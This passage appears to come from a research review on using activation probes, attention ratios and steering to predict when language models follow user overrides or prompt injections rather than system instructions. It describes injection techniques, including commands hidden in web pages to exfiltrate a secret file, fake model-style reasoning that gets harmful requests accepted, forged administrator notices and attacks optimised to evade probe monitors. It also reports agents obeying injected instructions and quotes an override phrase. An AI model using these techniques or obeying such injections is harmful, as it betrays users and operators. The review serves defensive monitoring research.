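Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled study of system–user conflicts. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as JSON against plain English, past against present tense, and a reply of under 30 words against a detailed one. They combined the pairs with 50 tasks, five wordings of the system prompt and five of the user's message, and tested each pair again with the two demands swapped between system and user. All eight models satisfied a demand at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it, so nearly every win for the user is an override rather than a failure to follow the system prompt that would have happened anyway.

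The study also has a same-channel control, in which the user's message contains both demands in the same order. The System Authority Delta measures the effect of moving the first demand into the system prompt:

delta = (share of answers following the system's demand) − (share following that demand when it comes first in the user's message)

Without this control, a model's preference for whichever demand comes last could be mistaken for a lack of authority when the system prompt loses. The delta was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, so putting a demand in the system prompt made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to follow it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B for their main probing experiments because it followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

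With outcomes this lopsided, ordinary accuracy is misleading. Take 1,000 conflicts of which the system wins 100 and the user 900. A program that always predicts "user" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two outcomes:

BA = ½ × (share of system wins predicted correctly + share of user wins predicted correctly)

A program that always predicts "user" gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also randomly discarded cases where the user won until the two outcomes were equally common. They left out answers that satisfied both demands or neither, though an operator's monitor would still have to score them.

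They compared their probes with a classifier that received no activations. It saw only metadata: which pair of demands was in conflict, how the two messages were worded, and which demand was the system's. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, because some demands nearly always lose. These are the best results at the last prompt token, where "Fisher discriminant" is the variance-adjusted difference of means:

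| Probe | Layer | Balanced accuracy | Margin over metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 0.81 | 1 point |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 | 12 points |
| Fisher discriminant | 26 | 0.97 | 17 points |

With randomly shuffled labels, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, so the probes were not just memorising examples. Predicting from the difference of means is hardly more accurate than predicting from the metadata.

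The 17 points may overstate what the activations add. The metadata classifier adds up a separate weight for each pair and each wording, so it can't learn that "ignore all previous instructions" works well against one rule and badly against another. Activations can reflect such combinations. A classifier that uses only the prompt text can sometimes do nearly as well as a probe. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used probes at the last prompt token to predict whether an agent would ask a question or act, and they reached an AUROC of about 1.0. On Qwen models, a baseline built only from the content of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99.

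Balp-Straffon and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models. The peak for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.951, at the last token of the finished answer, and the peak for gpt-oss-20b was 0.930, at the first token of the answer. Neither peak is a forecast, because both come from tokens in the answer itself.

The appendix also has results by category of demand. Probes trained and tested on the same category averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for gpt-oss. Probes trained on one category and tested on another averaged 0.50 and 0.56. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop from pooled to within-category accuracy, but much of the pooled accuracy seems to come from telling categories apart, and what remains hardly transfers from one category to another. Heo and colleagues' probes, trained without conflicts, had the same weakness.

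The same appendix reports that probes did well when trained and tested at the same token position, apparently even at the last token of the system prompt. The user's text comes after that token and can't affect its activations, but a probe can still detect the system's demand there. Nearly every demand in this data set is always paired with the same conflicting demand, so the user's request can usually be predicted from the system prompt alone. When the researchers moved this probe to later positions, its accuracy fell to between 0.47 and 0.53.

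For the 20-word case, an operator would want to know how well a probe predicts the outcome when the system prompt stays the same and only the users change. One of the 41 pairs is about length, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report a separate probing score for it.

### The limit set by chance

A probe applied before the answer is written cannot predict the effects of random sampling, because the activation at the last prompt token is the same every time the model processes the same prompt. If the model follows the user with probability q, the best possible probe is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). For example, if Llama follows the user's demand for 100 words in 60% of reruns and keeps to 20 words in the other 40%, no probe at the last prompt token can be right more than 60% of the time on that prompt. A balanced accuracy of 0.97 is possible only because most prompts in the data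 have a nearly certain outcome.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses reruns to measure when agents decide to follow instructions injected into tool results, which are third-party text. It restores the context in which the agent first sees the injection and lets the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations in which the agent complies estimates q at that moment, without access to activations. Applied to user text, the method would show how uncertain the outcome still is when the prompt ends. This matters most for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before the answer.

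### Injected instructions and conflicting documents

The abstract of *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that linear probes can tell whether a model is carrying out its original task or an injected one. It also says that the signal transfers to other models, injection templates, injected tasks and established benchmarks, and that a single steering vector significantly reduces successful overwrites. If the signal transfers that widely, it is more general than the one Balp-Straffon and colleagues found. But the abstract gives no accuracies and doesn't distinguish injections typed by a user from those in third-party text. Without a baseline that uses only the prompt, the result is hard to judge.

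Conflicts between a document and what a model has memorised are less directly relevant than conflicts between instructions, but they help show how early the outcome can be predicted. Zhao and colleagues trained two probes on Llama3-8B's activations at the last prompt token. One detects whether a document contradicts what the model has memorised, and the other predicts which of the two the model will use. The conflict probe peaked at layers 13 and 14, while the outcome probe improved until layer 16. They infer that the model detects the conflict first and then chooses.

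Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave two small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the first Pokémon game. Both documents were third-party text, so neither outranked the other. A difference-of-means direction at layer 13 of Qwen3.5-0.8B showed which document the model was using, with an AUROC of 0.994 on unseen questions. The direction's score still followed the chosen document when the researchers swapped the documents' order, so it did not simply favour the true answer. The AUROC for Gemma 3 1B was 0.980.

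These readings come from the answer tokens, as the model writes "1989". Qwen's probes were much weaker at the last prompt token. A monitor built this way could still interrupt a long answer, but it could not give a warning before the answer begins. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes can identify the winner of a system–user conflict before the answer begins. The two cases differ in model size, the kind of conflict and how many examples share the same conflict. One plausible reason for the different results is that 41 recurring pairs of demands let a probe learn which side usually wins, whereas each pair of documents concerns a different fact.

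The one thing Assefa and Cho could predict from the end of the prompt was whether Qwen would tell the user that the documents disagree. The AUROC was 0.77 for any mention of the disagreement and 0.86 for answers that also refused to take a side. The signal was strongest at layer 17 and had its own direction. A model can therefore choose a source without disclosing the conflict, and a probe for one behaviour can't replace a probe for the other.

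### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's direction might influence the model's choice or only correlate with it. Steering can help show which, but the two main experiments on system–user conflicts seem to disagree.

Zeng tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more obedient to the system prompt by steering it with a vector derived partly from conflicts in which it obeys readily. The vector was the mean activation over prompts with a majority and a minority, minus the mean over system–user prompts. In one example, the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user asked for it fewer than twice. With weak steering, the answer contained it four times. With strong steering, the answer contained it 20 times, as the system prompt required, but the prose was clumsy and repetitive. When Zeng swapped the two demands, strong steering produced 339 uses of "like", violating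 the system prompt. In a conflict over length, a random vector of the same size also shortened the answers when Zeng added enough of it.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following whoever gave the instruction. The 339 repetitions inside a looping nonsense phrase are poor support for that conclusion, since large perturbations probably just damaged the text. More importantly, the vector contrasts two kinds of prompt rather than conflicts that the system won and conflicts that it lost, so its failure is little evidence against the directions that Zeng's own probes found.

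Balp-Straffon and colleagues did steer along directions from outcome probes. They used four conflicts, each both ways round, with 96 answers for each of the eight combinations. A rule-based filter removed broken answers first, because one setting had appeared to reach 27.6% compliance when 98.3% of its output was repetition. These are the shares of the remaining answers that followed the system, with all vectors applied at layer 12:

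| Steering vector | Answers following the system |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Logistic probe for a single conflict | 11% to 26% |
| Fisher discriminant | 15.6% |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, same strength as the single ones | 39.5% |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, best strength | 53.0% |

Steering along a direction built from outcome probes can quadruple compliance, but the Fisher discriminant, which separated the outcomes best on these conflicts at this layer, had almost no effect. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering.

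The eight combinations show how far this effect depends on the role. For bulleted against numbered lists, and for answers starting with "Hello" against "Greetings", compliance rose above 65% whichever version the system message specified, which could not happen if the vector merely favoured bullets. For the other two conflicts, steering worked when the system message specified plain English or the present tense, but failed completely when it specified JSON or the past tense. The model would probably use plain English and the present tense anyway, so the vector may just be returning it to its default behaviour. Some of the apparent success with the present tense was also false, because the checking program accepted steered answers that had slipped into the future tense.

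The evidence for a role-sensitive direction therefore comes mainly from two formatting conflicts in one model. This evidence is narrow, but it is better than Zeng's case studies. The two experiments used different steering directions, so their results don't contradict each other.

Assefa and Cho also steered the models' choice between documents. Qwen's unsteered answers used the second document in 51.5% of cases. Adding the direction raised this to 74.7% and subtracting it lowered it to 32.2%, while random vectors left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In Gemma, steering had a very small effect, changing 28 choices in 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random vector.

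For prompt injection, *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) distinguishes what a model's activations contain from what affects its behaviour. A probe could tell injected from harmless inputs with at least 80% accuracy in every layer, yet interventions in the first 37% to 44% of the layers had a negligible effect. For prompts that sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to resistance, replacing the layer 24 state at the end of the prompt with the average state from resistant cases raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%. A random change of the same size lowered it to 15%, so disturbance alone can't explain the rise. But using the average state from compliant cases left the rate at 54%, so the layer doesn't work like a two-way switch.

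The forum post *steering role confusion* tests a theory that injections succeed when a model mistakes third-party text for the user's. Adding a vector for "User-ness" made more attacks succeed. This suggests the model's representation of who wrote a text affects whether it complies, although it doesn't show that a probe predicting the outcome uses that representation.

### Does a monitor need a cause?

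An operator might insist on a causal direction because any other direction can stop tracking the behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that a probe shared with the model changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. A monitor that relies on probe-only features could raise a false alarm. It could also miss an override if a new kind of user message changes the behaviour without affecting those features. The metadata baseline illustrates this risk, since a probe that has learned that demands for JSON usually lose won't help an operator whose prompts all demand JSON.

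A monitor, however, only has to predict the outcome. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering along the directions of working hallucination probes corrected 0% of hallucinations, across several architectures and sizes. It interprets the directions as correlates of the model's commitment to an answer, which are still useful if the operator has a fallback, such as declining to answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a similar case in clinical triage, where a signal for hazards had an AUROC of 98% but four kinds of intervention failed to make use of it. Developers already build monitors on probes without first proving that the probed directions cause the behavior. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites probes that detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute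 than classifiers that read the text.

Steering is also an unreliable test of whether the model uses a direction. A failure may mean that the same information travels by another route, or that the added vector pushed the activation to a place no real prompt reaches. Success doesn't guarantee a good readout either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that produced the right task behaviour more than 90% of the time, although the answers could not be read from the model's intermediate states by converting them directly into token scores. (A trained probe might have done better than this conversion.)

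The activity that a probe scores may help cause the model's choice, or it may be an effect of that choice. It may also come from something in the prompt that influences the choice separately, such as the wording of the user's demand. A monitor can work well with an effect. Assefa and Cho's signal may be an effect, because across 30 questions a preference for one answer's first token typically appeared by layer 4 or 5, while the activity of the neurons that feed their direction diverged only around layer 11. The third case is dangerous because the score then reflects which overrides were common in the training data and gives no information about what the model is doing now.

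An operator therefore needs evidence that the score follows the choice when the prompt stays the same, but doesn't need a causal direction. Steering along the probe's direction can't provide that evidence, because it tests whether the choice depends on the score. The value edits in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* suggest a better experiment. An operator could take a prompt with the 20-word limit and the demand for 100 words, boost the stored vectors of the limit, and recompute the last prompt token. The prompt's words don't change, so a probe that only detects the type of conflict should give about the same score. In some conversations the edit will restore the short answer, and in others the model will still write 100 words. The edit itself may shift the score a little in both groups, but if the score moves clearly further where the answer became short, the probe is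 tracking the outcome.

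## Detecting a competing instruction versus detecting its influence

To train an outcome probe, a researcher has to run the model on every example and check its answer. Labeling data for a presence probe doesn't require running the model, because whoever inserts a competing instruction knows which inputs contain one. Many prompt injection detectors learn from presence labels, and some reach an AUROC close to 1.0. Even a detector that scores perfectly on these labels is a poor predictor of whether the model will obey the inserted instruction.

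### Two probes on the same attention weights

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds of probe on the same measurements. Each prompt gives the model a task, such as classifying a film review as positive or negative, and a text to process. In the attacks, the text also contains an order to output only a fixed phrase. Five of the six prompt templates put the task in the system prompt and the text in the user's message, so the attack appears where a user's demand would. But the text is only material to process, so it shouldn't contain instructions.

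The probes read attention weights, not the residual stream. For each attention head, Qin and colleagues add up the weight that the last prompt token puts on the instruction (S_ins) and on the text (S_data), and compute the attention competition ratio:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the task, 0.6 on the text and 0.1 on the template's markers, ρ is 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer yields 1,024 ratios, and both probes are linear classifiers that take these ratios as input. A penalty during training sets many of the probes' weights to zero.

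The presence probe learned to separate attacked inputs from clean ones. The outcome probe's training data contained only attacked inputs, labelled by whether the model had obeyed the attack. These are averages over four tasks and six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

| Probe | What it has to rank | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Attacked inputs above clean ones | 1.000 |
| Presence | Successful attacks above failed ones | 0.707 |
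| Outcome | Successful attacks above failed ones | 0.953 |

The perfect score is partly due to easy data. Every attack explicitly specifies the response the model must give, and a separate language model given only the text scored 0.985. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is harder and uses more of the network. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe uses about ten attention heads, while the outcome probe uses 100 to 300.

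Qin and colleagues also note that the two probes' weights are nearly orthogonal. As with Zeng's directions, this is weak evidence of two separate mechanisms, and the gap between 0.707 and 0.953 is stronger evidence.

Part of the outcome probe's success could come from recognising the template. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages for Qwen3-8B classifying reviews, with 500 attacks per template. The system refuses an input only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

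| Template (each adds to the one above) | Successful attacks refused | Failed attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Task and text in the user's message | 170 of 178 | 40 of 322 |
| Task moved to the system prompt | 246 of 265 | 21 of 235 |
| Tags around the text | 34 of 43 | 42 of 457 |
| "Output:" after the text | 44 of 50 | 28 of 450 |
| Reminder of the task after the text | None succeeded | 1 of 500 |
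| Warning to ignore instructions in the text | None succeeded | 0 of 500 |

Most of the successes come from two templates. If we pool all six templates, a classifier that recognises only the template would have an AUROC of 0.85. But each row uses a single template, and the probes still separate successes from failures well within a row. In the second row, which comes closest to a conflict between a system prompt and a user's message, they flagged 93% of the successful attacks and 9% of the failed ones. The wording of the attacks could still explain some of this separation, since there were six types of attack and some may work better than others.

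Moving the task into the system prompt raised the number of successful attacks from 178 to 265. Balp-Straffon and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

A system that refuses every injection it detects would have refused all 2,464 failed attacks in the table. The two probes together refused 132. On average across all six models and four tasks, they refused 18.4% of failed attacks and caught 93.2% of successful ones. A single probe trained on all inputs with outcome labels did almost as well, at 18.7% and 92.9%. The improvement therefore comes from the outcome labels, and using two probes adds little.

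The method worked less well when Qwen3-32B had to translate text enclosed in tags. The probes missed 94 of 359 successful attacks and caused refusals for 31 of 141 failed ones. They are also vulnerable to an attacker who can read their scores. In a test on Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues optimised the attack text to lower the outcome probe's score, and the system caught only 33 of 45 successful attacks.

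The outcome probe's average score over many attacks also shows how well a template resists them. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, average resistance measured this way had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the attacks' actual success rate. An operator could use the score to compare different wordings of the 20-word limit. Running the model and counting the words would answer the same question directly, so the probe's main advantage is that the model doesn't have to generate the answers.

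### Registering an injection and acting on it

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained presence probes on the residual stream of agents doing simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. All the injections were in tool results, so this is evidence about third-party text. Each time an agent was about to respond, Dong and colleagues recorded the activation near the start of the assistant's turn. They labeled it positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

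Dong and colleagues tested eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. In the strictest test, the kind of task, the attack template and the system prompt were all absent from the training data. The best layer's AUROC still ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, but they picked that layer by its score on the same test, which inflates the result a little.

How well a probe detects exposure has little to do with how vulnerable the model is. Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 24.1% of the runs where it met an injection, and GLM-5.2 did so in 0.4%, yet their probes scored 0.976 and 0.949. Dong and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B read the recorded conversations of other agents. Its probe detected injections about as well as the probe on the agent that had produced the conversation. Because Qwen3-8B was only reading, its activations mainly reflected what the text contained rather than what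 the other agent was about to do.

The reading position matters. These are the best layers' AUROCs on the strict test for the two models where Dong and colleagues compared positions:

| Position | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Four positions around the start of the assistant's turn | 0.973 to 0.980 | 0.925 to 0.944 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

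The signal that a competing instruction is present is therefore strongest before the agent acts, and a monitor can read it then. Assefa and Cho's outcome probes on Qwen3.5-0.8B performed best in the answer itself, so the best position for detecting a user's demand may not be the best one for detecting that it has overridden the instruction.

Dong and colleagues compared the labels directly on Qwen3-8B. Probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed reached AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 on held-out data, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. The agent may still have several turns left when the probe makes its prediction, so part of the outcome is undecided. The lower scores therefore don't show that the activations contain less information about the outcome than they could.

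The signal also exists before a model has learned to act on it. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have had no instruction tuning, reached 0.964 and 0.945.

Dong and colleagues studied what happens after a model registers an injection, using 634 turns in which the Qwen3-8B agent had met an injection and the probe had detected it. Another language model read the agent's reasoning and its next action. In 30.9% of turns, the agent never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In 47.0%, it recognised the risk but didn't respond safely, and in the remaining 22.1% it decided not to follow the injection and acted accordingly. These conversations came from the two hardest settings, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

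An explicit defence was a reliable sign that the attack would fail. Of the 140 turns with a defence, 130 came from conversations where the attack eventually failed. The reported figures imply that another 142 turns came from failed attacks even though the agent had shown no adequate defence at that point, so a missing defence was not a sign that the attack would succeed. Labelling turns by what the reasoning mentions would therefore produce a different probe from labelling them by what the agent finally does.

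A presence probe can still trigger a useful defence if a false alarm costs little. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, Dong and colleagues insert a few sentences at the start of the agent's reasoning. They state that the tool content may contain a side task and that the agent will work only on the user's request. The agent then continues. This table shows four of the six models in their test:

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With probe-triggered text | Normal tasks done, no defence | Text at every turn | Probe-triggered text |
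|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |

Inserting the text at every turn stopped attacks about as well, so the probe's benefit is to avoid disrupting normal tasks. The probe doesn't have to predict whether an attack would succeed, because the agent keeps working either way. A plain warning in the system prompt was nearly enough for Qwen3.5-27B, where it cut the attack success rate to 3.4%, but attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded 38.8% of the time.

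Even the inserted text sometimes failed. In one case, the user wanted a well-rated French restaurant in Paris open on Sunday. The agent kept to this task in its reasoning and correctly chose a restaurant, but then sent the email the attacker had asked for. Kariyappa and Suh would call this a failure of realisation.

Dong and colleagues also investigated what their probes detect. They gave each model pairs of opposite statements about its situation and measured which one it rated as more likely. Then they checked which statements' ratings correlated with the probe's score. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was never the best match. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For the three models that attackers rarely manipulated, the best matches concerned the influence of injected instructions on the model's own plans. This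 hints that some presence probes also detect influence, but it is a correlation across eight models and depends on which statements the researchers thought to test.

### Five detectors, split by whether the attack worked

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran five methods on the same prompts and scored successful and failed attacks separately. Each user message contained a task and a third-party passage, labelled as external content, that contained the attack.

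Two of the methods look for the presence or recognition of an attack. *PIShield* (2025) describes a linear probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token, trained to separate injected from clean prompts. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic developed as a general tool for reading activations, turns an activation into words. It uses the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the top layer, at the same position and later ones:

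J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_l estimates what the activation contributes to the top layer, and the model's output matrix converts that estimate into token scores. When Claude reads search results that contain an injection, words such as "injection" and "fake" appear in this readout. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on how strongly such words appeared. The probe also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so it could not block a response before the model started writing it.

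*Attention Tracker* (2024) relies on what it calls the distraction effect, in which certain heads shift attention at the last prompt token from the original instruction to the injected one. The method uses a few artificial attacks to find these heads. Its score is one minus their average share of attention on the original instruction. This share is nearly the same as Qin and colleagues' ratio, but Attention Tracker uses no outcome labels and weights the selected heads equally.

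The other two methods were Dong and colleagues' exposure probe and a role probe, which measures how much a passage resembles system text inside the model. The role probe comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026).

For each model, Gupta and Tembey compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. The table gives the AUROC against the harmless prompts:

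| Method | Qwen3.6-35B, successful | Qwen3.6-35B, failed | Gemma-4-26B, successful | Gemma-4-26B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield had the highest overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.935, but on both models it detected failed attacks better than successful ones. An operator who raised its threshold to reduce false alarms would therefore tend to miss successful attacks first. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may influence the answer but leave a weaker sign of recognition. They distinguish "recognition awareness" from "influence awareness", and classify Attention Tracker,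 the role probe and the exposure probe under influence awareness.

The exposure probe doesn't fit this division well. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe on the residual stream at the end of the prompt, trained on presence labels. Yet on both models, one of the two probes favours successful attacks and the other favours failed ones. The probes use different layers and different training data. Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo conversations and PIShield on pairs of clean and injected prompts. Whether a presence probe favours successful or failed attacks can therefore depend on details unrelated to what its labels mean.

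The attacks themselves might also explain part of the pattern. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. These replacements make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and they add a sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. That sentence could draw attention to the passage whether or not the model follows the instruction. But it can't be the whole explanation, because only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen are replacements, and Attention Tracker shows almost the same gap there. Passage length might also contribute, since a longer passage has more tokens that can receive attention.

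The study covers two models of similar size and a single prompt format, and it adapts every method. PIShield receives the whole prompt instead of the untrusted text alone, and the exposure probe was trained on agents' conversations but tested on single prompts. The table therefore does not rank the methods in their original form. Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 1.000 on Qin and colleagues' data but only 0.794 and 0.707 overall here, which shows how much its performance depends on the attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests whether Attention Tracker's heads and threshold carry over to agents, and proposes replacing the threshold with a linear discriminant classifier.

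### Role confusion

A role probe measures whose text the model takes a passage to be. To train one, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The probe had to tell from a token's activation h_t which markers surrounded it. Since the words were identical in all five versions, it could learn only the effect of the markers. Its output for the user role is a token's "Userness":

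Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

"CoTness" is the same quantity for the model's own chain of thought, and "Systemness" for system text.

On real conversations, these probes responded more to style than to markers. When Ye and colleagues put users' messages inside tool markers, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models tested. They call this role confusion. They argue that an injected command succeeds because it sounds like the user, so the model gives it the user's authority.

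Ye and colleagues tested this with third-party text by hiding one fixed command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command was to send a secret file to an outside server. They introduced it with 212 different templates, for example by stating that the following text was from the user, and measured Userness only on the command's own tokens. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

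In another experiment, the user's message contained a harmful request and fake reasoning, written in the model's style, that concluded the request was allowed. Rewriting the fake reasoning in plainer language cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts that included both versions, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

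Systemness also falls steadily the further a token is from the start of the prompt, and inserting new system markers doesn't restore it, so a word limit at the end of a long system prompt may register only weakly as system text. This position effect also complicates Gupta and Tembey's comparison. Their role score is the Systemness of the untrusted passage, which may be higher in a short prompt because the passage comes earlier.

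Mogford, a professional tester of AI systems, repeated the fake-reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. He reproduced the main effects, but among attempts in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which would succeed. The range from 9% to 90% may therefore come mostly from mixing two versions of the text, one of which works far better.

Mogford then tested whether the probe's direction causes the behaviour, using 16 harmful questions. Steering along the direction changed the probe's reading but hardly changed how often the model complied. His control, a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, also had little effect, so the steering may have been too weak to show whether the probe's direction has a causal role. Replacing the activations of the whole fake passage with those of the plain version cut the attack's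 success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. He left the question open but leans toward treating role confusion as a side effect, partly because about 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lies outside the directions that the role probe uses.

Charles Ye (charlescye) agreed that the probe's directions are downstream measurements. He replied that the paper's causal claim is about role confusion itself, and that the evidence comes from varying the text. In the web page experiment, the command stays the same and only the template changes. Changing the template changes Userness, and attacks succeed more often when Userness is high. Any hidden factor that produced this pattern would have to respond to role markers and to false claims about the speaker, and Ye argues that such a factor would be role perception or part of it.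 He considers the fake reasoning experiment harder to defend because the rewriting changes many things at once.

His argument requires that the template affect obedience only through the perceived role of the command. This is doubtful because the words "the following text is from the user" stay in the prompt, and the positions where the model prepares its response can attend to them directly. The template could raise the command's Userness and also make the model more likely to obey for a separate reason. The experiment described earlier in *steering role confusion*, where adding a Userness vector made more attacks succeed, is more direct evidence for Ye's argument, but he says his own team's promising steering results turned out not to be robust.

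An operator could use Userness as a warning sign without settling this, provided that it still predicts which attacks succeed when the style of attack stays the same. Ye and colleagues report that it does among templates that all claim to come from the user. Mogford's result suggests that CoTness doesn't predict success when style stays the same.

### What carries over to text from the user

Like TaskTracker, the presence probes in this section are poorly suited to user messages, which are supposed to contain instructions. *PIShield* acknowledges that it may raise false alarms when the text it checks legitimately contains harmless instructions, as nearly every user message in a chat would.

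A presence probe retrained to detect only demands that conflict with the system prompt still couldn't reliably predict which instruction the model follows, because the conflicting demand is present either way. If Qin and colleagues' results carry over, the probe would rank conversations where the system prompt was overridden above those where it was followed somewhat better than chance, but far worse than a probe trained on outcomes.

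Their way of training the outcome probe transfers more easily. A researcher can collect conversations that all contain both the limit and the demand, count the words in each answer to see whether it kept the limit, and train the probe only on these conversations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues already train probes for system–user conflicts this way, using activations instead of attention ratios.

The ratio needs to change because it counts the whole user text as competing with the instruction. Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its weight on the system's limit, 0.1 on "at least 100 words" and 0.5 on the rest of the user's message, which is about bicycles. The original ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the user's demand gets more weight than the limit. Counting only the two demands gives 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67. This requires locating the user's demand first, which is harder when the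 user implies a length without stating one, as in "this is for an essay, so please be thorough."

Role scores are only partly useful for detecting that a user has overridden an instruction. High Userness is a warning sign in a web page but normal in a user's message. High Systemness could still reveal a user who pretends to be the system, for example with a fake notice that the administrator has lifted the word limit, and high CoTness could reveal one who imitates the model's reasoning. But users often override instructions without any such pretence. "Write at least 100 words" reads like ordinary user text and may still override the limit, in which case a probe has no role confusion to detect.

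An operator also can't copy the inserted reasoning from Dong and colleagues' defence, because it calls the new text untrusted and tells the agent to follow the user. A version for user text might remind the model that the operator's limit still applies. A false alarm would then only add an unnecessary sentence, so a presence probe for conflicting demands might be good enough to trigger the reminder. But the reminder would have to reflect what the operator permits, or it would stop users from changing lengths they are allowed to change. It might also fail against determined users, as Kariyappa and Suh's warnings sometimes did.

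## Whether the probe reads the override or something that accompanies it

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. If most of the overrides in its training data come from long conversations, and most of the cases where the model kept to the 20-word limit come from short ones, the probe can score well by detecting only the length of the conversation. A feature that predicts the label in a particular data set but isn't the property the label stands for is called a shortcut. A message's position, formatting, topic and the data set it came from can all become shortcuts.

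A small calculation shows why the usual held-out test misses this. Let an activation have two components with independent noise of variance 1. An override raises one component by 1, and a long conversation raises the other by 3. If every override in the training data happened in a long conversation and everything else was short, the Fisher discriminant gives the override component a weight of 1 and the length component a weight of 3. The table compares this probe with one that uses only the override component:

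| Test | Probe trained on this data | Override component only |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations with the same pattern | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Overridden and followed cases of equal length | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Short overridden cases against long harmless ones | 0.04 | 0.76 |

A random split gives the test set the same pattern as the training set, so a researcher would see only the top row and choose the worse probe.

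### Shuffled labels and scrambled text

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to help interpret a probe's accuracy. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe that does almost as well on the control task as on the real one may be accurate because of its own capacity. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a simpler, related check in which they trained the probe on shuffled labels.

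Neither check would reveal that the probe relies on length instead of overrides. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both, so the probe's accuracy falls to chance whichever one it had relied on.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, give an example with third-party text. They replayed recorded web tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes screenshots as well as text, and pasted a banner with a malicious instruction onto one screenshot per recording. A linear probe separated the steps with a banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492, so memorisation could not explain the result.

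They then changed only what was inside the banner, keeping its position, size and colours, and applied the original probe:

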